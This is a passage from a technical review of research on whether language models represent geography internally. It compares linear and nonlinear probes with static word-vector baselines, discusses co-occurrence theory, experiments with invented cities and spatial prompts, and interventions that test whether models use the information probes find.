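The label depends on words in the question, such as "north", not on where the wards are, so the experiment doesn't test whether a map carries over. It does show that a probe with a nearly perfect score on a random split can lose a quarter of its accuracy when only the region changes. The cause is unclear. Five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored within 0.2 points of one another on the new region, which suggests something in the questions limited the score. Radouane and colleagues note that they used only two regions and only linear probes.

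They also withheld words instead of regions. A probe trained on "north", "close" and "within" questions, among others, still recognised "east", "far" and "borders" questions with 80 to 83% accuracy for the same five models.

Chu and colleagues tested the language models' own output on missing areas, so a probe could not have supplied the geography. They trained their models on Airbnb descriptions that left out parts of Los Angeles and London. For locations in the training data, models given coordinates as text were best at reproducing the descriptions. For the missing areas, models given a continuous numerical encoding of the location did better than those given text.

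The models write these descriptions themselves, so no probe can have supplied the geography. But Chu and colleagues had trained them on location data for this purpose. Even when that data left out an area of Los Angeles, it included the surrounding city. Predicting that a flat in the missing area is a short walk from the beach is much easier than placing a country on a continent that was absent from the training data.

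## How much of the map do fixed word vectors already contain?

When a probe finds geographic information in a hidden state, the language model's layers may have computed it from the name, or it may already be present in simpler statistics about which words occur together. Static word vectors, such as those from Word2Vec and GloVe, help distinguish these possibilities. They involve no computation over the input, so "Nancy" gets the same vector whether the text is about the French city or a person. If a probe does as well on these vectors as on hidden states, its success is no evidence that the layers add anything. *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* recommended comparing new models with old ones for this reason.

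### Word2Vec against BERT

Liétard and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, for the names of 3,527 cities. They probed Word2Vec alongside GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Their linear probe was a Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and their nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 100 units. These are the average errors in kilometres:

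| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-Large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

Shuffling the coordinates raised the errors to about 6,900 km for the linear probe and 8,000 km for the nonlinear one, so every model contained some geographic information. But only BERT-Large beat Word2Vec with the linear probe, and no language model beat it with the nonlinear one. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models had learned only limited geographic knowledge.

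Word2Vec had the advantage of more training data, at least 100 billion words of news compared with BERT's roughly 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. But the Lasso penalty may have put Word2Vec at a disadvantage. Liétard and colleagues set the penalty by hand to one value for all the models, and a fixed penalty affects vectors with small entries more because they need larger weights. That could be why Word2Vec improved by 835 km with the nonlinear probe while every language model got worse.

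Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak result to model size, since the largest of these models had 345 million parameters. (They call it 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, but it is about 200 times smaller.) They also object that older studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities. Both objections are reasonable, and answering them requires testing word vectors on the same places as Llama-2.

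### The same places and the same probe

Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, their split into training and test places, and ridge regression, but replaced the hidden states with word vectors. For a name of several words he averaged the vectors, which is a crude baseline. For example, "Salt Lake City" becomes the average of "salt", "lake" and "city", none of which has much to do with Utah.

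Averaged over latitude and longitude, R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec, 0.59 for fastText (which also uses pieces of words), and 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

Some of this gap could come from ambiguous names. An averaged vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the town in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has vectors for Wikipedia entities as well as for words, so the two places called Paris have separate vectors. The next table covers the 5,984 test places with an entity vector. Its last column shows how well the probe orders places within a country. To calculate it, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders.

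| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
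| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz emphasises that the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because R² squares the errors, placing a few names on the wrong continent lowers it more than thousands of small misses. Pythia must therefore place most names much more accurately than the entity vectors do, but make some worse mistakes. So whether Pythia adds anything to fixed vectors depends on the metric.

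About 11% of the places have no entity vector, and these are harder for every representation. Llama-2-7B's R² falls to about 0.70 on them, so all the scores in the table are somewhat higher than they would be on the full set.

When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's input embeddings over all the tokens of each name, before any layer had processed them, the probe got 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as with static vectors. Most of the model's advantage therefore comes from what the later layers do beyond joining the pieces of a name.

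### What the language model adds

Much of that advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz's country-mean predictor scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so only 3 to 4% of the variation in the world set lies within countries.

Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude for Llama-2-7B is 0.36, so the predictions account for about an eighth of the variation there. Barenholtz also replaced each of the model's predictions with the average prediction for all test places in the same country. This discards everything the probe had found about positions inside countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because the scatter of the predictions within a country added more error than their weak ordering removed.

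Barenholtz then asked how much of the geographic information in the hidden states is also in the word vectors. He fitted a linear map that predicts each hidden state from the same place name's static vector, and subtracted the prediction. This removed at most a third of the variation in Llama-2-7B's hidden states, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference.

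### Taking country membership out

Both kinds of vector encode country membership, which could account for all of their overlap. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted from each hidden state the part that a linear map could predict from the place's country. R² then fell to 0.01 or less for both Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B.

A model with a perfect map would have done almost as badly, so this result is not strong evidence against a map. The subtraction gives every country the same average hidden state, so a linear probe must predict the same average latitude for Norway and Chile. The probe can explain only the variation within countries, which caps R² at about 0.04 even if the hidden states contain nothing but correct coordinates.

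A probe trained on what remained of Llama-2-7B's hidden states ordered places within countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23 on nearly the same places, presumably because it uses most of its weights to separate countries. So the hidden states contain considerably more within-country detail than the ordinary probe recovers.

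Barenholtz next removed the part of the static vectors that goes beyond country membership. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after a random removal of the same size. GloVe therefore contains some of this finer ordering, but most of it remains after the removal.

The finer ordering within countries does not necessarily amount to a map. Large countries have the most variation to explain, and a model could order American places fairly well by state, which many of the place names include.

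### Missing continents

When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. When the Americas were left out, the Llama-2-7B probe was off by 152 degrees of longitude for the typical American place.

The scores look worse than they are, because R² compares a probe with the mean of all places, including those on the continent left out of its training data. Barenholtz's counts of places and approximate centres for the continents suggest that always guessing the mean position of the remaining four continents would score roughly −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B did slightly better than this baseline and GloVe did worse, but neither could place the missing continent.

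A linear probe on a real map would also have to extrapolate here, so the failure is only weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

### Which words point east

Static vectors let researchers trace the signal back to words. Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vectors of about 16,000 frequent words were to the vector of every place name, then correlated each word's similarities with the places' coordinates.

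Places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", which people use in Britain, India and Australia but not in America. Places further west were closer to the names of American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". Places further south were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". The words closer to northern places included "theorem" and "xerox", which Barenholtz does not try to interpret. The strongest correlations were about 0.45.

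In an earlier version of the study, which covered 86 well-known cities, Barenholtz subtracted each city's similarity to "warm" from its similarity to "cold". The difference correlated with latitude at 0.61.

However, no single group of words accounts for the whole signal. Barenholtz removed the 20 directions that country names mostly occupy from the GloVe vectors. The R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, about three times the drop when the same was done with comparable random words, but most of the signal remained.

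### From co-occurrence to coordinates

These experiments show that word vectors contain geography. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the source of the wave patterns that let a weighted sum recover coordinates, also explains how the geography gets there. The theory starts from a table with one entry for every pair of words:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

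P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word. An entry of 0 means that the pair occurs together as often as chance would predict, and an entry of 0.5 means about 1.7 times as often. Methods like Word2Vec approximately choose vectors whose products reproduce this table:

w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij

If the entries depend only on the distance between places, the vectors have to reflect that distance. Take four towns, A to D, evenly spaced along a coast road, and suppose that the entry halves with every town along the road:

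| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A standard calculation splits the table into four patterns, its eigenvectors, each with a strength. The word vectors have one entry for each pattern, and stronger patterns produce larger entries. Here the patterns are, leaving out their scale:

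| Strength | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.54 | 1 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The strongest pattern is nearly the same for all four towns. The second pattern orders them along the road. Measured from the middle of the road, the true positions are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and a linear probe using only the second pattern predicts them with an R² of 0.98. Adding the fourth pattern makes the prediction exact, with a weight of 0.7 on the second pattern and 0.1 on the fourth. The vectors therefore contain the towns' positions along the road, although they were built only from how often the names occur together.

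On a whole globe, the corresponding patterns are called spherical harmonics. The smoothest is constant, and the next three are the coordinates x, y and z. If the places in a text covered the Earth evenly and their co-occurrence depended only on distance, a linear probe could therefore read the globe coordinates directly from the word vectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the result from distances to any symmetry in the co-occurrence table.

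Vectors can preserve distances even if they lie on a curved surface. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if the cosine similarity between nearby representations falls as the things they represent get further apart, the shortest path along the surface has the same length as the real shortest path, up to a choice of unit. RSA usually measures distances along straight lines between hidden states, which cut across such a surface, so it could miss a map that distances along the surface would reveal.

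### Do distant cities appear together less often?

The theory depends on co-occurrence falling with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics* measured this for months and years, but for the US states it assumed a curve, chosen by eye, that halves about every 14 degrees.

There is direct evidence for American cities, though the effect is weak. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, collected over 500,000 articles from the *Guardian* that mention the 100 largest cities of the contiguous United States. They fitted a formula modelled on gravity:

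c_ij ∝ c_i·c_j / d_ij^β

Here c_ij counts the articles that mention both cities, c_i and c_j count the articles that mention each, and d_ij is the distance between them. The best-fitting β was 0.23, so doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by about 15%. For articles about disasters β was 0.61, so doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by about a third. For sport it was only 0.08. Hu and colleagues left out pairs that never appeared together. If most of those pairs were far apart, the real decline is steeper.

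Such a weak effect could make it hard to build a map from joint mentions alone, but the theory does not need them. *Symmetry in language statistics* reports an experiment that set the entry for every pair of months in Wikipedia's co-occurrence table to zero, as if no two months occurred together more often than chance. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season and their links to the months preserve that order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to produce the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work.

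The researchers argue that geography works the same way, although they ran the experiment only on months. Barenholtz's word lists fit this idea. Two Australian towns can have similar vectors even if no article mentions them together, because people write about both with British spellings.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Words that are more steps apart in the tree occur together less often, so the theory predicts tree-like vectors rather than a map. Countries and provinces also form a tree. If borders affect how people write more than distance does, the vectors will contain nested regions, which a probe could turn into approximate coordinates.

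### Does an origin in word statistics rule out a map?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark in *muddles about models* that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas. He called a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them "no substitute for a map". Barenholtz's results quantify this objection, with averaged word vectors achieving more than half of Llama-2-7B's R² and entity vectors nearly nine tenths.

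Marcus also points to the cities that the probe placed in the Atlantic. Some of these errors may come from the probe itself, because the ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the mean of the training places, which lies across the ocean from America.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors had two advantages. Each one already represents a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test places. Language models can use context to work out which meaning a word has. For example, "May" is also a verb, so its word vector lies off the circle that the other months form. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a correction that fixed vectors cannot make. Even with the places already identified, the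 entity vectors' median error is more than three times that of Llama-2-7B.

Marcus's objection is also weaker than it seems. A model trained only on text can learn a map only from the statistics of text, so a representation can come from those statistics and still be a map. The vectors for the four towns on the coast road contain the towns' exact positions, which came only from co-occurrence. On this reading, Barenholtz's result shows that word vectors also contain a blurred map. *Symmetry in language statistics* comes close to this view when it describes such structure as "a form of perceptual grounding" in models trained only on text.

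Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every probe result next to the result for static vectors on the same items, and that they say whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure.

The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he used only the world set from Gurnee and Tegmark's three sets of places. Sorting places by country accounts for nearly all of the score on that set. The New York set would be a harder test for word vectors, because knowing the country doesn't help locate places within a single city.

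## What do probes find when researchers invent the map?

A probe may put Dallas in the right spot because of sentences about Texas in the training text, and a comparison with word vectors can only estimate how much they contribute. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing places. A code such as "p417" doesn't appear in newspapers, belong to a country or share vocabulary with its neighbours. If a probe recovers its position, the information came from the training data or the prompt, and the researchers know exactly what they put there. However, such an experiment shows what a model can build from clean data, which may differ from what Llama-2 built from the web.

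### A city made of distances

Xia and colleagues scattered 1,024 places at random over a 100 by 100 km square and gave each a single new token as its name. They then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on sentences that give the distance and compass direction from one place to another. No sentence contained coordinates. The model saw 80% of the 523,776 possible pairs of places.

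These sentences determine the map without stating it. If C is 30 km east of A and B is 40 km north of C, then B must be 50 km from A, even if no sentence mentions A and B together. A model could memorise some 840,000 distances and directions one by one, or it could store the positions of all the places, which take only 2,048 numbers and also give the answers for the missing pairs. The trained model answered for those pairs with average errors of 0.11% for distances and 0.79% for directions. When it was trained on only 40% of the pairs, the errors were 2.6% and 5.4%.

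To look for the positions themselves, Xia and colleagues ran each name through the model and took the hidden state after the last layer. They trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers on 90% of the places and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 1.18 km. For the same model before the extra training, the error was 39 km, about the same as always guessing the centre of the square. Two somewhat larger models gave errors of about 3 km.

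An invented city has no countries, so the probe cannot succeed by learning where each country lies, but it could still succeed by recognising which training places are near a test place. With about 920 training places on 10,000 km², the nearest is about 1.6 km away on average, so a probe that did only this would do nearly as well as the MLP. Leaving a whole district out of the probe's training data would test for this, but Xia and colleagues did not try it. They did train the model further on yes-or-no questions about whether a place lies inside a given circle or triangle, and kept a quarter of the places out of those questions. Accuracy was 97 to 98% for the withheld places, about the same as for the others, so the positions carried over to a kind of question that was not in the original sentences.

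The linear probe missed by 4.99 km. Xia and colleagues conclude that nonlinear probes are more accurate, but they fitted the linear probe without a penalty, which put it at a disadvantage. This model's hidden states have 896 entries, so the probe needed 897 weights for each coordinate. If the split was the same as for the MLP, it had only about 920 places to learn them from. The formula for the excess error of an unpenalised regression, d/(n − d − 1), then gives about 36, so the squared error would be about 37 times that of the best possible linear probe. The measured squared error was only 16 times that of the MLP, so a ridge penalty might have closed the whole gap.

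The linear probe failed to predict distances from concatenated hidden states, and a penalty would not help it. Its direction predictions were also off by 52 degrees, compared with 3.5 degrees for the MLP.

Xia and colleagues also compared distances between hidden states with distances on the map, as RSA does. For sets of three places, the side lengths and angles of the triangle formed by their hidden states correlated strongly with those of the triangle on the map. The match is much closer than for the countries in GPT-Neo, probably because an invented place has no properties except its position.

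### Learning positions from routes

In a second stage, the model trained on descriptions of shortest routes along the city's named roads, which run one kilometre apart. Routes give less direct evidence of position than distances do, but they were enough for a rough map. The MLP probe error was 11.3 km for a model trained on routes alone and 3.5 km for one that had learned the distances first.

The distance-trained model could also use its map for routes it had never seen. Xia and colleagues left 200 places out of the route data and then asked for routes between them. None of the model's routes was exactly right, but they started 5 km from the right place on average, compared with 49 km for a model without the distance training.

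An MLP probe could also recover the current position after each step of a written route, with an error of about 3 km, compared with 18.7 km for a linear probe. But when the researchers replaced one road in a route with another, the model's next step was correct only 12% of the time. These results are compatible because an error of 3 km spans three roads. The hidden state seems to encode the area, but not the exact junction the model would need to choose a valid turn.

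### Accurate answers without a readable map

Xia and colleagues repeated the first experiment, but trained the model only to produce the answers to questions such as how far one place is from another, rather than to predict every token of a running text. The table compares the two versions. The results for positions come from the MLP probe, and those for unseen pairs come from the model's own answers.

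| Training | Distance error, unseen pairs | Direction error, unseen pairs | Position error | R², east–west / north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.2 km | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Questions and answers | 0.003% | 0.025% | 23.1 km | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| None | – | – | 39.2 km | −0.01 / −0.10 |

Probes recovered positions much less accurately from the version that gave far better answers. The distances between its hidden states also matched the map poorly, and a probe on pairs of places did worse than guessing the same value every time, with an R² of −2.92.

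Xia and colleagues explain that question-and-answer training does not score the model's predictions of the place names, so nothing directly shapes the names' vectors. They conclude that a model does not strictly need a well-structured arrangement of places to predict unseen relations. Their explanation is plausible, but errors in the answers still change the names' vectors. The question-and-answer run also had a learning rate about three times lower and batches four times larger than the other run, so the names' vectors may have kept more of their random starting values.

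The choice of layer may also matter. A name's hidden state after the last layer affects only the prediction of the next token. The answer comes later, and the model computes it using attention to the name's states in earlier layers. In question-and-answer training, the name's map position could therefore be encoded in the middle layers and fade by the last one, the only layer that Xia and colleagues probed.

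The model must encode the places' positions somewhere. It gave the distance between two places it had never seen together to within a few thousandths of a percent, and only their names identified them. What it had learned about each name must therefore fix that place's relation to all the others, which is equivalent to a position. An R² of 0.5 in this case shows that the probe was applied to the wrong layer or could not decode the representation. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the same mismatch between accurate answers and weak probe results with real stars in gpt-oss-120b.

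### Adding new cities to an old map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* trained networks on questions about numbered cities. In one network, the map formed within roughly the first 15% of training and barely changed afterwards. In a network that learned all seven geometric tasks at once, the strongest principal components looked like a world map even without a probe.

Park then invented 100 more cities, called them Atlantis, and placed them in the middle of the Atlantic. He continued training the seven-task network on questions about them, one or two tasks at a time. Training on angle questions alone let the network use the new cities in its other tasks too, while training on distance questions let it use them only for distance.

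Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the invented cities of Atlantis. When the network had learned about Atlantis from questions about angles and compass directions, the probe put the cities roughly where they belonged. When the questions had included distances, its errors were nearly ten times larger. If Atlantis was part of the training from the start, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so the ocean setting did not cause the larger errors.

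This is a held-out region test with a known answer. A linear probe can locate a region missing from the probe's training data if the network represents that region in the same coordinate system as the others. It is easier than Barenholtz's test with missing continents because Atlantis has land on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate.

Distance questions did harm in Park's study, but Xia and colleagues' model built a map of a city from distances. Their sentences paired distances with compass directions, and their model learned all the places together, which may explain the difference. Park offers no mechanism for the failure and calls the link with distance a correlation.

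### Maps organised by moves

A network may not need coordinates to learn to find its way. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained models on routes through four-by-four and five-by-five grids. In the late layers, a linear probe recovered each square's two coordinates along perpendicular directions. But the study also found hidden states that grouped squares by the moves they allow (a corner square allows only two). As a result, squares at opposite ends of the grid can lie close together in the hidden states.

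*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for a model the size of GPT2-XL trained on random walks through Manhattan's real street plan. Linear probes could identify intersections from the hidden states, and a simpler method, taking differences between average hidden states, did so even better. Nearby intersections tended only weakly to have similar directions, and the legal moves at an intersection had more effect on how the model arranged these directions. RSA against street distances would therefore give this model a low score, although its map of Manhattan is highly accurate.

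### New training data for real cities

Chu and colleagues used real neighbourhoods in Los Angeles and London, so the names in their Airbnb descriptions carry associations, but they controlled the location data. They gave each model a description, asked for its coordinates, and took the hidden state at the point where the coordinates would begin. They fitted a separate MLP probe at each of five layers. The error usually fell with depth and was lowest near the last layer, which makes sense because the next token at that position should be part of a coordinate.

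The probe's training and test sets came from a random split of the descriptions. One listing often yields several descriptions with the same coordinates, such as one giving its distance from the beach and another its distance from a particular street, and these can end up in both sets. A probe can also learn where Santa Monica is from any training description that mentions it. These shortcuts make the absolute error hard to interpret, but they affect the comparison between trained and untrained models less, because the descriptions are the same for every model.

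Chu and colleagues also tried a method without a probe. They asked the models for a description at each point of a regular grid over the city, took the hidden state just before the answer, and sorted these states into ten clusters. The clustering algorithm received no coordinates. For untrained models, the clusters were scattered over the city, apart from some faint bands. For models that received locations as a continuous numerical encoding, the clusters formed connected districts with clear boundaries. However, this encoding already gives nearby points similar numbers before the language model processes them, so clustering the raw encodings in the same way would show how much of this spatial order the model added.

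### Reading "above" in a prompt

Researchers can also describe a layout in the prompt, without training the model further. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* uses sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. The main model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained probes to identify the relation from the hidden state of the last token before the full stop. The linear probe's accuracy was 1.00 in all three layers for which the study gives scores, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

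However, the sentence contains the relation word, so a program that searched for the string "above" would also score 1.00. Attention can carry that word forward to the last token. The researchers tested the probes on objects absent from the training sentences, which rules out memorised object pairs but not a probe that reads the relation word.

The researchers also tested whether relations add up like directions in space. They averaged the hidden states for each of "above", "right" and "above and right", then compared the third average with the sum of the first two. For the four diagonal relations in a plane, the cosine similarity averaged 0.40 in the full hidden states of layer 24 and 0.99 after projection onto the strongest principal components. With all three dimensions of space, the projection raised the average from 0.34 to 0.93, but some composed directions were still 30 degrees or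 more from the sum.

An invented example with five entries shows how a projection can do this:

| Phrase | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above + right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "above and right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.41. If we keep only h₁ and h₂, they are identical, because the phrases differ only in the entries that the projection discards.

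The match within the plane is still unlikely to be luck. Two random directions in a plane lie within 8 degrees of each other less than 5% of the time, and all four diagonals came within about 8 degrees of their sums. So the relations add in a small part of the hidden state. But a cosine of 0.40 means the sum accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the composed vector. And since "above and right" contains both words, a hidden state that only recorded which relation words had occurred would add up in the same way.

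How closely opposite terms point in opposite directions also depends on the projection. The study describes "above" and "below" as pointing in opposite directions, which would give a cosine of −1, but the published values are all positive. Since the plots show them on opposite sides, the researchers presumably reversed one direction in each pair first, so that 1 would mean exact opposites. On that reading, left and right are nearly exact opposites in the full hidden states of layer 24, at 0.96, but above and below reach only 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After the projection, all three pairs exceed 0.97.

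The researchers also tried steering the model by adding the direction for a relation to its hidden state just before it answered where an object was. The answer changed to the new relation in 74.3% of 600 cases. Steering always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it is spread over several tokens, but this does not explain why the single word "behind" had the lowest success rate.

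They counted a success whenever the answer contained the right word. Adding a direction that makes the word "above" more likely would pass this test even if the model did not represent how the cup and the table were arranged. A better check would be a question whose answer depends on the layout but doesn't name the relation, such as which object would get wet if the upper one leaked.

### Layouts that take some working out

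An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used three kinds of prompts in which no single word gives the answer. A relational prompt states, for example, that B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, and asks where E is relative to A. A second kind gives a starting direction and a list of turns, and asks which way the person ends up facing. The third, program execution, starts at the origin of a three-dimensional grid and lists moves, reflections and rotations. They trained linear probes to recover the relative position, the heading or the final coordinates.

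For English prompts, these are the best R² of any layer and the model's own accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Relational | Heading | Program execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probe | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy | 49% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probe | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy | 4% | 2% | 2% |

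Llama's accuracy is so far below chance that the model probably rarely replied with an option letter. The published figures need some care, because the peak for program execution in Qwen is about 0.25 in the text but 0.402 in the results table, and the table lists layer 31 as the best for the base version of Qwen, which has only 28 layers.

An and colleagues read the scores as partial and fragile spatial representations. For the relational prompts, a much simpler explanation gives the same number. Their recipe places each new letter next to a randomly chosen earlier letter, for 3 to 10 sentences, and asks about the last letter relative to the first. A prompt has 6.5 sentences on average, but only about 2.5 of them lie on the chain that connects the two letters. Now take a probe that ignores the letters and just subtracts the number of "left" sentences from the number of "right" ones. It adds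 up all 6.5 steps when only 2.5 matter, and with the best scaling its R² is 2.5/6.5, or 0.38. (If the recipe also enforces its rule that the last letter never refers directly to the first, the figure is 0.42.)

A word count would therefore match the probes without representing any layout. It would also explain the zero for headings, because no weighted count of turns predicts the final heading. Whether a left turn leaves someone facing east or west depends on all the other turns. An and colleagues did not compare their probes with a word count, which a probe would have to beat to provide evidence of a layout.

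The scores could also be too low for technical reasons. The probes were trained on 2,000 prompts, fewer than the number of entries in a hidden state (3,584 in Qwen and 4,096 in Llama). In the instruction-tuned models, the scores also peaked in the middle or later layers and dropped sharply towards the end, unlike those of Chu and colleagues' probes. The next token in Chu and colleagues' experiments was part of a coordinate, whereas here it is the letter of an option, and the last layers have little use for a position once the model has chosen an option.

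### Links or coordinates?

A probe for coordinates assumes that the model works out a position for each item as it reads. The model might instead store each stated relation separately and combine them only when a question requires it. Qin, Cohen and Reddy tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), using family trees, age orderings and similar relations in 11 open models. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation. They did so equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they did not need ordinary associations with the names.

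To see how the models stored the relations, the researchers ran two prompts that differed only in the first statement. The first prompt says Beth is Alice's daughter, and the second says Beth is Alice's mother. Both then say that Beth has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and Alice's sister in the second. The researchers then took the hidden states for the statement about Carol from the second prompt and inserted them into the first. If those states encoded Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. If they encoded only her link to Beth, the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

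In most tasks and models she remained the granddaughter. Qin and colleagues conclude that models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when asked, although some answers, especially about families, shifted towards the other prompt. They did not test maps. If models treat described streets and rooms in the same way, a coordinate probe would find little even in a model that answers every question correctly, because the model would not compute the coordinates until a question required them. An and colleagues' models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are below the size at which Qin and colleagues found reliable inference, so a larger model might give a different result on the same prompts.

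## Do models use the geography that probes find?

The question-and-answer model of the invented city gave almost perfect distances, although a probe could barely recover its map. A probe may also recover a map that does not affect the model's output. To find out whether a model uses the geographic information, researchers change its hidden states and observe how the output changes.

### Information the model doesn't need

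Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, knowing it could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did about as well on networks trained on both tenses.

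The networks had started from GloVe vectors, which already carry information about tense. When they started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. Geographic information could persist in the same way. Static word vectors already encode roughly where places are, and a language model's layers might pass this information along without using it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's hidden states. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. It had been right 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they deleted the same number of random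 directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy, property removed | BERT's accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT hurt its performance, but removing information about where phrases start did not, even though a probe could find it. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt performance.

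The last row shows why the control matters. Removing grammatical relations appears to severely damage BERT's performance, but deleting 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional hidden states does nearly as much harm.

Whether a model uses the information a probe finds can also depend on the task. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so BERT may use that information slightly after all.

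### How an intervention works

Most interventions on geography shift a property instead of deleting it. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest change to a hidden state that moves the predicted latitude by Δ degrees is:

h′ = h + (Δ / ‖w‖²) · w

If w is (3, 4), then ‖w‖² is 25, and moving a place 50 degrees north means adding (6, 8), which has length 10. The researcher puts h′ back into the network, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model writes something that fits the new latitude. A matched control adds a vector of the same length in another direction, such as (8, −6), which leaves the probe's latitude unchanged. If both changes affect the answer equally, the effect is not specific to latitude.

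*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses such controls in a study of which language a model replies in. The researchers draw random directions and scale them to the same length as the real change. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, these random directions are almost at right angles to the direction being tested.

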